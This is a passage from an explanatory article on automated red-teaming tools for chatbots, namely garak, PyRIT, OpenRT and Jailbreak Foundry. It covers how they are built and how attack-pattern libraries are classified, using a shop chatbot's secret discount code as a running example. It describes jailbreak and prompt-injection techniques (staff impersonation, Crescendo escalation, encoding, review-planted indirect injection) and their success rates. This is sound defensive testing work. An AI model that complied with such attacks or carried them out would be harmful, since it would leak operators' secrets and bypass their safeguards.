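# Automated adversarial input generation for testing AI chatbots: attack-pattern libraries, modular design and coverage

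## What are adversarial input generators for chatbots, and why are they used?

An adversarial input generator is a program that writes messages meant to make a chatbot break its rules, sends them to the chatbot, and records which ones worked. Developers and security teams use these programs to find weaknesses before an attacker does. This is a form of red teaming. Security specialists borrowed the term from warfare to describe attacks that expose a system's weak points (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024).

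The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A company that puts such a chatbot on its website usually uses someone else's model and adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot reads before the user's message. For example, an online shop's system prompt might include a discount code, MAPLE20, that its support chatbot may apply to orders that arrived late but must never reveal. The model reads the system prompt and the customer's message as one run of text, any part of which can influence the reply. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct adversarial messages, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace chatbots' vulnerability to these messages entirely to that design choice.

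### One test from start to finish

Suppose the shop's security team wants to know whether a customer could talk the chatbot into revealing the code. A single test has five steps.

1. Choose a goal. The goal is the forbidden behaviour that the test tries to cause, here a reply that gives away MAPLE20.
2. Build an input. The generator might take a stored pattern, such as a message whose writer poses as a member of staff, and insert a request for the code.
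3. Send it to the target, which is the model or complete chatbot under test. The shop tests its complete chatbot, system prompt and filters included, because that is what customers use.
4. Judge the reply. The judge is whatever decides that an attack worked. A few lines of code that search the reply for "MAPLE20" would catch a plain leak, though not a reply that spells the code backwards.
5. Record the input, the reply and the verdict, so that the team can repeat the test after a repair.

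One adversarial input together with its result is an attempt. If the attack takes several messages, the whole conversation counts as one attempt.

The goal comes from the shop's rules. Another shop might want its chatbot to hand out codes freely, and the same reply would then be correct. Drawing on earlier work, Derczynski and colleagues make the general point that a tester can speak of an attack only if the builder has made clear what the application should and should not do.

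A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and may try. For the shop, the attacker could be an anonymous customer who controls only the messages in the chat window, may open as many conversations as they like, and has never seen the system prompt. This is called black-box access, because the attacker can only send inputs and see replies. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the model's internals, especially its weights (the numbers set during training), and can calculate which changes to an input make the reply they want more likely. An outsider can also use a white-box attack if the shop's chatbot runs on a model whose weights anyone can download. They can search for a working input on a private copy and then try it on the shop's chatbot.

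Damianakis and Psounis write the black-box version as a search problem. The target reads a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and pieces of data *d*, such as documents or web pages. The attacker places a text *x* in *u* or *d*, the target produces a reply *R*, and a judge checks *R* against the attacker's objective *O*. The attacker wants the *x* with the highest value of

Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = True].

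The expression contains a probability because the same *x* can produce different replies. In their threat model, the attacker knows what kind of application the target is but not the exact wording of its system prompt, much like the shop's customer.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the operator's or user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis point out that people define a jailbreak by what it attacks and an injection by how it works, so one message can be both. A message is not an injection if there are no operator or user instructions to override, however it is phrased.

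Revealing the discount code is an injection, not a jailbreak, because the reply breaks only the shop's rule. No developer trained the model to refuse to write "MAPLE20", and the same model without the shop's system prompt would print that string for anyone who asked. If a customer got past the shop's instructions and then obtained instructions for a weapon, the attack would be both an injection and a jailbreak.

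Injections can also come from somebody who never talks to the chatbot. A customer who types an attack into the chat window makes a direct injection. If the chatbot reads product reviews, a stranger could make an indirect injection by hiding an instruction in a review, which the chatbot might read when another customer asks about that product. Model vendors publish rankings of the channels that a model reads. As Damianakis and Psounis summarize these rankings, the operator's instructions stand above the user's message, and retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. An injection succeeds when the model follows text from a lower channel instead of an instruction from a higher one.

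The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, however, defines prompt injection more loosely. According to Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Most jailbreaks of a deployed chatbot would also fit this definition. Two tools that both report results for "prompt injection" may therefore have tested different things.

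### Why testers automated the work

A chatbot has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible strings of 50 tokens. A program that had sent a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would by now have tried about 4 × 10^26. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that neither people nor machines can search this space by brute force. Even deliberate attacks seldom work; in the data they collected from two public attack competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. However, effective injections seem to follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies, such as disguise or social pressure, and a program can produce many variants of each. They present this as a hypothesis that further data could refute.

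Variation between replies adds to testers' work. Microsoft, whose AI Red Team attacks the company's own products before release, found that repeating an attack on ordinary software usually gives the same result, while a chatbot may answer the same input differently each time. The model, the application's own logic and any plug-ins can each contribute to the difference. Suppose a message gets the code out of the shop's chatbot once in 20 tries on average, with each try independent. A tester who sends it once has a 95% chance of missing the weakness, and one who sends it 20 times still has a 36% chance. A program can easily repeat the message hundreds of times.

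A team has to run these repetitions for each combination of harm type, form of input (text, images or audio) and attack strategy. Microsoft calls doing this by hand "exceedingly tedious and slow". In an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants, the company's team picked one category of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is Microsoft's account of its own tool, not a controlled comparison, but automation almost certainly saves time.

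Results also go out of date. Derczynski and colleagues note that providers update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so a prompt that worked last week may fail today. The reverse is worse for the shop, because an attack that failed last week may work after an update the shop did not ask for. With a program, the team can rerun the whole set of attacks after each update. Few firms could afford to have an expert do that, and the same researchers describe skilled testers as in high demand and low supply. They also cite interviews in which testers named online communities, especially on Twitter and Discord, as their main source of knowledge. Manual testing of this kind depends on one person's skill and is difficult for anyone else to replicate.

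Human testers are still needed. Microsoft uses automation for routine tasks and to flag risky areas, but leaves the search for blind spots largely to people.

### From hand-written prompts to public toolkits

Early testers wrote their prompts by hand and could miss a lot. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Researchers later paid people to write hostile messages in bulk. One resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 2,598 questions that open a conversation.

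In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the same basic method as the shop's test. One language model generated questions, the target answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) picked out the harmful replies. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted with only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million different questions, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

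Only 2.3% of those machine-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the questions in the human collection, and Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods find different failures. A tester who thinks only of hostile customers would miss many cases in which an innocent question triggers an offensive reply. The researchers also changed the instructions to the attacking model and found other faults, including replies that repeated private training data or gave out real people's phone numbers as the chatbot's own. Their approach needs only black-box access, and the judge can be as simple as a function that looks for a social security number, much like a search for MAPLE20.

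A flawed classifier raises false alarms and, worse, misses real failures. A test that finds no failures is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of questions the attacking model generated.

For a few years such methods existed mostly as research code, which Derczynski and colleagues describe as needing significant modification before anyone could use it on another model. Their tool garak collects published attacks in one program that a non-expert can run against almost any chatbot. It is based on the idea of Nmap, a scanner that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the replies. In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and acknowledged garak as earlier work in the announcement. Garak comes with its tests, whereas PyRIT is roughly a kit from which a red team builds its own. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for Microsoft's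 own testers. According to *PyRIT* (2024), they had used it in more than 100 operations by October 2024, including tests of Copilot products and the Phi-3 models.

### Who uses the tools in 2026

PyRIT and garak are both in active development. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists new releases of PyRIT in September and garak in October. It also lists Promptfoo, an open-source tool that developers can run automatically whenever they change their software. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose customers are businesses that want to find vulnerabilities during development.

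Model developers test at several stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attacker model that the company uses during training and before release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes continued testing after release, for a browser in which the model clicks and types for the user.

Firms that build on other people's models are further behind. Red Hat, which has built garak into its enterprise AI platform as a preview feature, believes that most organisations either skip adversarial testing or do it manually and ad hoc. Red Hat sells a remedy for this, so its estimate deserves some caution. A first test is easy to run, though. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) shows how a team that has just launched an internal chatbot can run a first scan on hardware it already owns, and the shop's developers could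 do the same.

As well as using programs, people still compete to attack chatbots themselves. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public attack contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports prize money of $300,000 in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

Guidance on how to organise these tests has begun to converge. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated October 20, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarised the phases when the draft came out in July. A test of the shop's chatbot would run roughly like this. The team agrees on goals and rules, works out which model family the chatbot uses and how it refuses, and maps every way text can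 reach it, including the product reviews. It then attacks the chatbot, checks whether a successful attack outlasts the conversation, for example by corrupting a stored memory, and estimates what a leaked code would cost. Finally, it reports its scores in a way others can reproduce and fixes the flaws it found.

Teams use an input generator mainly in the exploitation phase, but its records are also useful later. According to NeuralTrust's summary, the team turns each successful attack into a regression test, which it reruns after every change during development to check that the old fault has not returned.

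The urgency of this work is debatable. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, but Coker reports that it would not have made the list if risks had been ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clear cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far found little worth stealing. In either case, OWASP's main advice is sound. It recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. For example, the shop could remove MAPLE20 from the system prompt and have a separate program decide who gets the discount, so that an injection would have no code to reveal.

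## What parts is such a tool built from, and what does modular design gain?

The shop's team could test its chatbot with one short script that opens a chat, sends a message about the discount code, searches the reply for MAPLE20 and saves the result. To try another way of asking, they would copy the script and change the message. After a few weeks they might have forty copies, and they would have to edit every one if they changed chat provider. Developers of testing tools avoid this by dividing the program into modules that each do one job and exchange data in an agreed format, called an interface or contract. A developer can then replace one module without changing the others.

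### The parts and what passes between them

Most current tools have some version of the seven parts in the table below. The part names for garak and PyRIT come from the projects' 2026 documentation, and some differ from those in their 2024 papers. The third tool, OpenRT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

| Part | Job in the shop's test | garak | PyRIT | OpenRT |
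|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target connector | Sends a message to the chatbot and returns the reply | generator | target | model |
| Goal set | Lists forbidden behaviours, such as revealing MAPLE20 | intents (experimental) | objectives in a dataset | dataset |
| Attack module | Builds the message or runs the conversation | probe | attack, packaged as a technique | attack |
| Transformation | Rewrites the message, for example in French | buff | converter | no separate part |
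| Judge | Decides whether the reply gives the code away | detector | scorer | judge |
| Orchestrator | Decides what runs and in what order | harness | scenario and attack | orchestrator |
| Log | Keeps inputs, replies and verdicts | attempts and report files | memory | attack results |

The term "generator" can be misleading because in garak it refers to the connector to the chatbot, which generates the replies. The probe supplies the adversarial inputs. garak and OpenRT also have an evaluator that uses the judge's verdicts to calculate summary statistics such as the attack success rate (the share of attempts the judge counts as successful).

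The connector handles everything specific to one chatbot, so the other modules only send a prompt and receive text. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, it logs in, manages the connection and waits before retrying a request. *PyRIT* has connectors for the main model providers and can also operate a web browser, so the shop could test the chat window its customers use.

In garak, the object that travels from module to module is the attempt. A run in garak goes roughly like this:

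1. The harness selects a probe and the detectors that will read the replies.
2. The probe creates one attempt for each of its prompts.
3. If the tester has switched on any buffs, they produce new versions of the attempts, for instance in another language, and these replace the original list.
4. The probe passes each prompt to the generator, singly or in parallel, and stores the replies in the attempt.
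5. A buff that translated the prompt can translate the reply back.
6. The probe writes the finished attempt to the report file.
7. Detectors score the replies. An evaluator then turns the scores into passes and failures, and copies the successful attacks to a separate log.

An attempt also includes its probe's name and goal, any unusual settings and a list of scores from each detector, according to garak's *attempt*. The shop can use this record to find out which module caused a strange result.

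Tools count attempts in different ways. A garak attempt has one starting prompt but may hold several replies if the tester requests them. In an adaptive conversation, garak creates a new attempt at each turn, so it can record ten attempts where another tool records one. Some garak summaries count evaluations, which are attempts multiplied by detectors, so 100 attempts checked by two detectors become 200 evaluations. Anyone comparing totals from two tools has to check what each one counted.

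Conversations can also multiply, because garak continues from every different reply when the tester asks for several at each turn. With five different replies each time and one follow-up to each, a single opening message leads to 5 attempts at the second turn, 25 at the third and almost two million at the tenth, the default limit. To contain this growth, garak stops after a set number of attempts. It finishes each turn before starting the next, so the later turns are the ones left out. With a cap of 200 attempts in this example, the run would end during the fifth turn, and the shop would learn little about customers who wear the chatbot down slowly.

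### Separating the technique from the goal

How much a team can reuse depends on where the developers put the boundaries between modules. For testing, the most important boundary separates how an attack works from what it tries to obtain.

A regular garak probe combines the two. It has a fixed goal, and by default it also specifies which detectors garak runs. This is convenient for a first scan, because the tester only has to name a probe. It works less well for the shop, because some probes come with a detector that looks for missing refusals. Such a detector would report a success whenever the chatbot answered politely, whether or not the reply contained MAPLE20.

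The project is changing this. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* introduces a new kind of probe that applies one technique to many intents, garak's word for goals. For example, a role-play in which the chatbot imitates a fond relative is a technique, and giving out software product keys is an intent. The probe inserts a short phrase for each intent into its templates. The results form a grid of techniques and intents, which could show a team, for example, that the role-play obtains product keys but not hate speech. The maintainers still described the feature as experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

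A discount code is much like a product key. In principle, the shop could define "reveal the discount code" as an intent, link it to a detector that searches for the string, and then use every technique that exists in the new form.

The same feature includes a baseline, which tests whether the target shows the behaviour without an attack. Suppose the chatbot gives MAPLE20 to a customer who simply asks for it. If a role-play also obtains the code, that is no evidence that the role-play made a difference, and the shop has an easier fault to fix. Without a baseline, the tool would record the role-play as a successful attack. garak does not yet have complete tests for all the behaviours on its list.

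In PyRIT, according to Microsoft's *Attack Techniques*, the objective is what the tester wants from the target, the attack is the program that tries to get it, and a technique is an attack saved under a name with its settings and prepared texts. The catalogue lists 11 techniques built on seven attack programs. Four derive from Crescendo, a method that leads up to a forbidden request in small steps. All four use the same plain prompt-sending program and differ in the prepared text they load, so a tester can add another technique of this kind without writing new attack code.

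PyRIT also distinguishes the model under test from the model that writes the attacks. Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* calls them the objective target and the adversarial target. It recommends using a model without safety filters to write the attacks, since a filtered one may refuse.

OpenRT keeps its goals in a separate dataset, and testers can use any attack with them, but it has no separate component for transformations. Translation into a rarely used language and encoding in a cipher are complete attacks in OpenRT, whereas in PyRIT a tester can combine a translator with almost any other attack.

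### Replacing and adding parts

Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks. Almost any of them can be a dummy, such as a converter that changes nothing or a target that prints messages instead of sending them. The shop's team could use the printing target to read its messages before sending any to the chatbot. To test an image generator, a tester keeps the same attack program but replaces the target, gives the attacking model instructions about images and picks a judge that can process images.

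In practice, the components partly depend on each other. A connector to a chatbot needs the earlier messages of the conversation. An indirect injection needs two targets, because the tool has to plant the text in one place and trigger it in another. To attack the shop through its product reviews, the tool would post a review, record its location, and then ask the chatbot about that product. PyRIT keeps such information in a shared memory that the other components can read. But this was not enough when Microsoft's developers wanted one target to accept several separate prompts in a single request, and they had to change the architecture.

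OpenRT makes additions simple with registries, which are lists the program uses to look up modules by name. A developer writes a new attack in the standard form and adds one line to register it, and a tester then selects it in a configuration file. Neither has to edit the core program. Wang and colleagues have added 37 attacks this way. Of these, 35 need only black-box access and 10 use images. They ran the black-box attacks against 20 models, using the same judge throughout. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a similar but smaller system. Its *Attack strategies* describes five strategies, each of which receives a test case and a connection to the target and returns the conversation for a judge to score. A team can therefore run all five in one experiment and compare them.

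These common forms make attacks easier to count, but ranking tools by the number they hold can mislead because the totals depend on what is counted. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is at best a starting point, since they developed one of the tools, OpenRT. It counts nine methods in PyRIT and no more than 19 in any other competitor, but it includes only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treats variants as one. It also leaves out garak, which has more than 190 probes, many of them variants of one technique. The comparison marks PyRIT as lacking asynchronous execution, the ability to send the next request without waiting for the last reply, but in Microsoft's current documentation every PyRIT attack starts with an asynchronous call.

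The orchestrator also has to handle failures. OpenRT's orchestrator runs many attacks in parallel. If one crashes, it logs the error, stores the result as unsuccessful and carries on, so a single crash doesn't end a long run. But OpenRT divides successful attacks by all attempts, including those that crashed, so a night of network failures would make the shop's chatbot look safer than it is. garak counts unscoreable results separately. If the target never gave a usable reply for a goal, that goal appears as 0 out of 0, and the team can see that the test needs to be run again.

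A shared contract also has a drawback, because changing it can break the modules people have written for it. In PyRIT, Microsoft used to call the coordinating component an orchestrator and now calls it an attack. Version 1.0, released on 24 July 2026, made larger changes. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review, reports that this release renamed strategies as techniques, removed support for the old interfaces and stored conversations in a new form. Scripts and saved results from earlier versions need converting. If the shop had written its regression tests in the spring, some might not have run in August, when the team needed them to check an update. Recording which version of the tool produced each result is a sensible precaution.

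### The arithmetic of combination

The main gain from modules is multiplication. Suppose the shop's team has 50 goals, 12 attack patterns and five transformations, one of which leaves the message unchanged. It sends each input four times, because the chatbot's replies vary. The number of attempts is

50 × 12 × 5 × 4 = 12,000.

The team combines 12 patterns, 5 transformations and 50 goals, 67 items in all, into 3,000 different inputs. At four attempts per input, that makes 12,000 attempts. A thirteenth pattern would add 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 attempts, a sixth transformation 2,400 and another goal 240. If an attempt takes ten seconds, the original 12,000 take about 33 hours one after another, or 80 minutes with 25 parallel workers, the number Wang and colleagues assigned to each model. If the judge is a language model, every attempt needs a second call, and conversations need many more.

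Much of this work is redundant. Two paraphrases of a message from a supposed employee may differ in a few words and succeed or fail together. The four repeats measure how reliably one input works but test nothing new. If 100 attempts reveal the code, they could be similar messages that all exploit a single weakness.

Other combinations garble the request. Base64 encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. If the tool translates a message into French and then encodes it, a model that can decode Base64 can still read it. If the tool encodes the message first, the translator receives a meaningless string and may return anything. The shop's four real transformations form 12 ordered pairs, and the team would have to check each one. Some patterns also depend on an exact format, such as a database query, which a paraphrase would destroy. Other patterns do not fit certain goals.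 Rewriting a request in the past tense works on a question about how to do something, but it means little if the goal is to make the chatbot insult a customer.

A garbled message nearly always fails, and the log then records it as an attack that the chatbot resisted. Suppose 400 of 12,000 attempts succeed, a success rate of 3.3%. If a third of the messages were unintelligible and all of those failed, the rate among the rest is 5%. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a rebuilt version of a published attack that hides a key word and makes the target work it out. The original attack had a reported success rate of 68%, and the rebuilt version reached 88%. The paper attributes the increase to better retries and a steadier choice of the hidden word, which meant fewer messages were invalid or refused early.

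Tools offer some help with choosing techniques. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, a developer can list goals for which garak should never use a given technique. PyRIT's techniques have tags, so a tester can run only the "light" ones. garak's maintainers also limit which probes they add to the library, because each extra probe takes up every user's time and money. They ask for evidence that a new probe achieves something the existing ones do not, and for at least 30 or so prompts, since a percentage based on one prompt means little. The shop could save most of its budget by running each pattern without transformations first and printing a sample of the transformed messages before sending the rest.

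### How quickly can a published attack become a module?

Somebody has to write the thirteenth pattern as a module before it can add its 1,000 attempts. Researchers constantly publish new jailbreaks, and according to Fang and colleagues, engineers who add them to a testing framework by hand often finish weeks or months after publication. Fang and colleagues' system, Jailbreak Foundry, uses AI agents to add them instead, and it provides the best available measurement of how much a shared contract helps.

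Each attack only has to provide one function that produces the adversarial input and declare its settings, with their types and default values. A shared library of 2,014 lines of code handles everything else, including contacting model providers, retrying failed requests, recording results and counting costs.

Three agents write each module. The planner reads the paper, its appendices and any released code, then writes a detailed specification that includes the exact templates, the order of steps and the default settings. The coder turns the specification into a module and tests it until it runs. The auditor then compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns it to the coder if a step is missing, a setting is wrong or an unexplained addition changes the attack's behaviour. This cycle repeats up to a fixed number of rounds. The researchers used Gemini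 3 Pro as planner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as coder and GPT-5.1 Codex as auditor.

Finally, the system runs the module under conditions as close as possible to the paper's and compares the two success rates. If the module's rate is more than ten points lower, another agent gets one chance to find and fix the cause.

Fang and colleagues produced 30 attacks from 26 papers in this way. Planning, writing, testing and auditing a module took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes, not counting the run that measures its success rate. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents processed 3.86 million tokens per attack, most of them read from cache. Even if an engineer then spent an afternoon checking the result, this would be far quicker than the weeks or months that manual work can take.

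The researchers also report that shared code makes up 82.5% of the average module. This figure sounds more informative than it is. They add the whole library to every module, whether or not the module uses all of it. For an attack with *n* lines of its own, the reused share is

2,014 / (2,014 + *n*).

The shared library makes up 95% of the combined code for the smallest module, which has 101 lines, and 59% for the largest, which has 1,385. Doubling the library's length would raise the average share even if the library became no more useful. A comparison with the original code is more convincing. For the attacks originally released with working programs, the total fell from 22,714 lines to 9,549. In three attacks examined more closely, the core logic shrank only slightly or stayed the same length. The savings came mainly from the surrounding code for sending requests, loading data and keeping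 logs, which a shared framework should replace.

A quick module is useful only if it reproduces the attack. The success rates of the 30 modules were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. Individual results range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The mean absolute difference is 5.7 points by the researchers' count, or 5.9 when recalculated from the success rates they list, because three of the printed differences do not match those rates. Eighteen modules are within five points of the published result, six are between five and ten points away, and six are further off.

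Errors of this size can change which attacks a tester prioritizes. In the original papers, the hidden-word attack succeeded 68% of the time and ISA, which rephrases a request so that its purpose looks harmless, succeeded 72%. The rebuilt versions scored 88% and 56%. The original order was uncertain because the papers used slightly different target models, but a team that relied on the modules would now rank the hidden-word attack well above ISA.

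The procedure also raises the average, because only modules that score too low get the extra correction, even though a module that scores 20 points above the original is no more faithful than one that scores 20 points below. Six modules received the correction, and their mean deviation improved from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the overall mean deviation would have been about two points lower, and so slightly negative.

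Success rates can deviate from the published ones for reasons other than coding errors, since model providers' systems can behave inconsistently and papers omit settings. The researchers compared four modules with the original programs by hand and found the central steps intact in all of them, including one whose success rate was 13.5 points too high. Released code helps a great deal to fill in what papers omit. In a test with five attacks, the modules averaged 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the original program, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The gain was about 5 points for an attack that consists mostly of a template and almost 49 for an elaborate multi-turn one. A paper alone may therefore be enough for a simple pattern but a poor guide to a complicated one.

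The researchers' selection of papers limits the result further. They accepted only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public lists of harmful requests. This makes the attacks comparable, but it also means they already share a structure in which a harmful request goes in, an adversarial text comes out, and a judge reads the reply. All 30 attacks are text-only jailbreaks that work without the target's weights. An indirect injection through the shop's product reviews would need somewhere to plant the text and a way to trigger it, and the study gives no evidence that the agents could build such a module in half an hour. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack outside the contract still needs manual engineering, since their system cannot change its own shared library.

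They also point out that the agents read papers and programs by strangers, which could contain prompt injections aimed at the agents. A team that uses such a system should treat everything the agents read as untrusted and run the resulting code in isolation.

### Fixed procedures and agents that choose

A module also fixes the order of an attack's steps. Some modules use a second language model to write each message in response to the last reply, but ordinary code still controls when the attack continues, restarts or stops. Suppose the shop's chatbot mentions in its fourth reply that it discusses codes only with staff. A human attacker would immediately pose as staff. A module built to repeat the same request a little more insistently each turn would continue to its limit without trying this, and the log would record that the chatbot had resisted.

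One remedy is to let a language model make these decisions instead of fixing them in code. Developers could offer the steps of an attack as separate tools, such as "rephrase the request", "go back two turns" or "score this reply", and the model would choose which to call next. It could still follow an established method, but it could also switch to another halfway through.

An agent could also assemble the whole test. The shop's team would ask whether a customer can obtain the discount code, and the agent would choose the connector, techniques, transformations and judge, run a first batch and adjust its choices to the results. This would help a small shop, which may not have the security expertise that Rubinlake says is needed to choose objectives, targets and scorers in PyRIT. Unlike a tool that simply tries every combination, an agent could also skip the garbled ones.

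Modular design may also produce better attacks, because the best method depends on the target. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that revise their message after each reply with attacks that try many independent variants. The revising attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4 (71.5% vs. 45.0%) but less often against GPT-5.1 (26.8% vs. 50.9%). An agent that detected such a difference early in a run could switch methods.

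Letting an agent choose the techniques does not always improve results, though. One of the rebuilt attacks, MAJIC, selects and combines several disguises by itself, and it succeeded against GPT-4o 86% of the time. FlipAttack, which disguises the request by rearranging its text in a single step, reached 98% against the same model, though with a different judge. When Fang and colleagues replaced their planner with a weaker model, the success rate of the most elaborate attack they tested fell from 100% to 46%, well below the 94% it reached with no planner at all. Their agents were writing modules, not choosing among them, but an agent that picks the wrong techniques for the shop could similarly do worse than a fixed list.

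An agent's choices also make results harder to compare. If it tries role-play in March and translation in June, a lower success rate in June may reflect the agent's choice of attack rather than the shop's repairs. The team can avoid this by letting the agent explore, then saving each successful sequence as a regression test, which is an ordinary module with fixed messages, settings and judge.

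## How are attack patterns described and sorted in a library?

A team that saves a successful attack as a regression test needs to be able to find it, know what it tests and avoid storing it twice. File names are enough for ten saved attacks, but several hundred need a library in which every attack pattern has a structured entry and a place in a classification.

### What an entry holds

Two published formats together include most of what a tester needs. One is the record format of PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions that Damianakis and Psounis merged from twenty public datasets. Each record has ten fields, including the original dataset, its label for the attack, whether a person or an algorithm wrote the text, and whether the injection is direct or indirect. No field is for a judge or a model that the attack has succeeded against. The other format, Fang and colleagues'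 results table for their 30 rebuilt jailbreaks, lists each attack's target model and judge, along with its date, technique labels, and reported and reproduced success rates.

The shop's team could combine the two. Its entry for the message from a supposed employee might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Staff claim, version 2 |
| Template | The writer claims to work for the shop, then makes the request in the slot |
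| Payload | A request to reveal the discount code |
| Technique labels | Authority claim, plain command (PIAtlas, October 2026) |
| Source and date | The shop's own team, 3 November 2026 |
| Parameters | Job title (text, default "warehouse worker"); repeats (whole number, default 20) |
| Required access | Black-box, through the chat window |
| Intended judge | Search for MAPLE20, then a person reads replies that hint at the code |
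| Known results | 3 successes in 60 attempts against the chatbot as it was on 3 November |

Parameters are the values a tester may change without rewriting the pattern. Fang and colleagues' system turns each one into a command-line option. The shop's team could then use an option to replace "warehouse worker" with "delivery driver".

Testers can use the access field to avoid scheduling a white-box attack on a chatbot that returns only text. The entry should also name the judge, because the wrong judge can miss a successful attack, such as one where the chatbot gives a code spelled backwards. A success rate also means little without knowing which target and judge were used. The 30 results in the table by Fang and colleagues come from four target models, two sets of harmful requests and six judge models, so a pattern listed at 90% is not necessarily stronger than one listed at 70%.

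### Separating the template from the payload

The template is the reusable wording of an attack, and the payload is the part that states the goal. In the shop's entry, the template contains the claim to work at the shop. The team can create a second test by replacing the payload with a request for another customer's address. Agent Security Bench (ASB), one of the datasets in PICorpus, combines five templates with 400 requests to produce 2,000 attacks.

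Separating templates from payloads also exposes duplicates. A program that compares whole texts won't match two messages that use the same template to ask for different things, but it will if both payloads are first replaced with the same placeholder. Damianakis and Psounis compared templates where they could separate them and whole texts elsewhere. They started with 868,374 records and removed 423,876 exact duplicates, or 48.8%. One family of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. They also found 542 templates that appear in two differently named collections, so a team that ran both would unknowingly repeat many of its tests.

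Even this comparison misses duplicates, because it treats two templates that differ by a single space as different. ASB's five templates distort the count more, because each mentions a tool whose name changes with the request. PICorpus therefore counts them as 2,000 templates, 43% of the 4,663 it holds outside one large competition. A library should replace such goal-specific names with placeholders too.

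Some attacks cannot be divided into a trick and a request. If a customer asks for a word that rhymes with the secret code, the same words serve as both, so a tester would have to write a new message for a new goal. PICorpus stores each of its 221,900 submissions as a whole text. The submissions come from two related games in which players try to coax a chatbot into revealing a password.

### Four ways to classify one input

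Damianakis and Psounis distinguish four axes of an attack: construction, delivery, goal and search method. A tester can change where the shop's staff message falls on one axis without changing where it falls on the others.

| Axis | What it records | The staff message | A change on this axis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | How the wording gets the model to comply | A claim of authority and a plain request | The request becomes part of a short story |
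| Delivery | How the text reaches the model | One message in the chat window | The same text in a product review |
| Goal | What the attacker wants | The discount code | Another customer's address |
| Search method | How somebody found the text | A person wrote it | A language model wrote it after twenty failures |

Many classifications mix these axes. For example, a single attack could belong to all four categories in a list of "role-play", "email", "data theft" and "machine-optimized". A team that counts its tests by such a list might collect a hundred email attacks, all built the same way, and believe it has tested widely.

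Keeping the axes apart also shows which part of an attack made it work. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, including one from August 2025 in which the browser company Brave took over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. The attack text was an ordinary instruction, one of the plainest constructions, hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. A tester who recorded only the construction would have missed the importance of hiding the text.

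A reader can see an attack's construction in its text, but not the search method that produced it. A string of nonsense characters may come from an algorithm that read the target's weights or from a lucky guess, so the tester has to record its origin when saving it. Goals raise a similar problem, because nobody can observe an attacker's intent directly. For this reason, HiddenLayer, a security company with its own taxonomy of adversarial prompts, separates objectives from tactics and techniques and treats an objective as an interpretation of behaviour. The shop's testers know their own goals, but if they add a suspicious message from the chatbot's logs, they should mark its goal as a guess.

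### PIAtlas: six decisions and six classes

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections only by how they are constructed. They kept the request fixed and asked what else in a message an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe what a model does with a text as six decisions, which is a simplified account of its behaviour, not of its internal architecture. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and the attacks that change that part form one class.

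| Decision | Class | Techniques | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Obfuscation | 8: altered characters, encoding, another language, fragments, overload, meaningless sequences, rewording, code-like syntax | The request is in Base64 |
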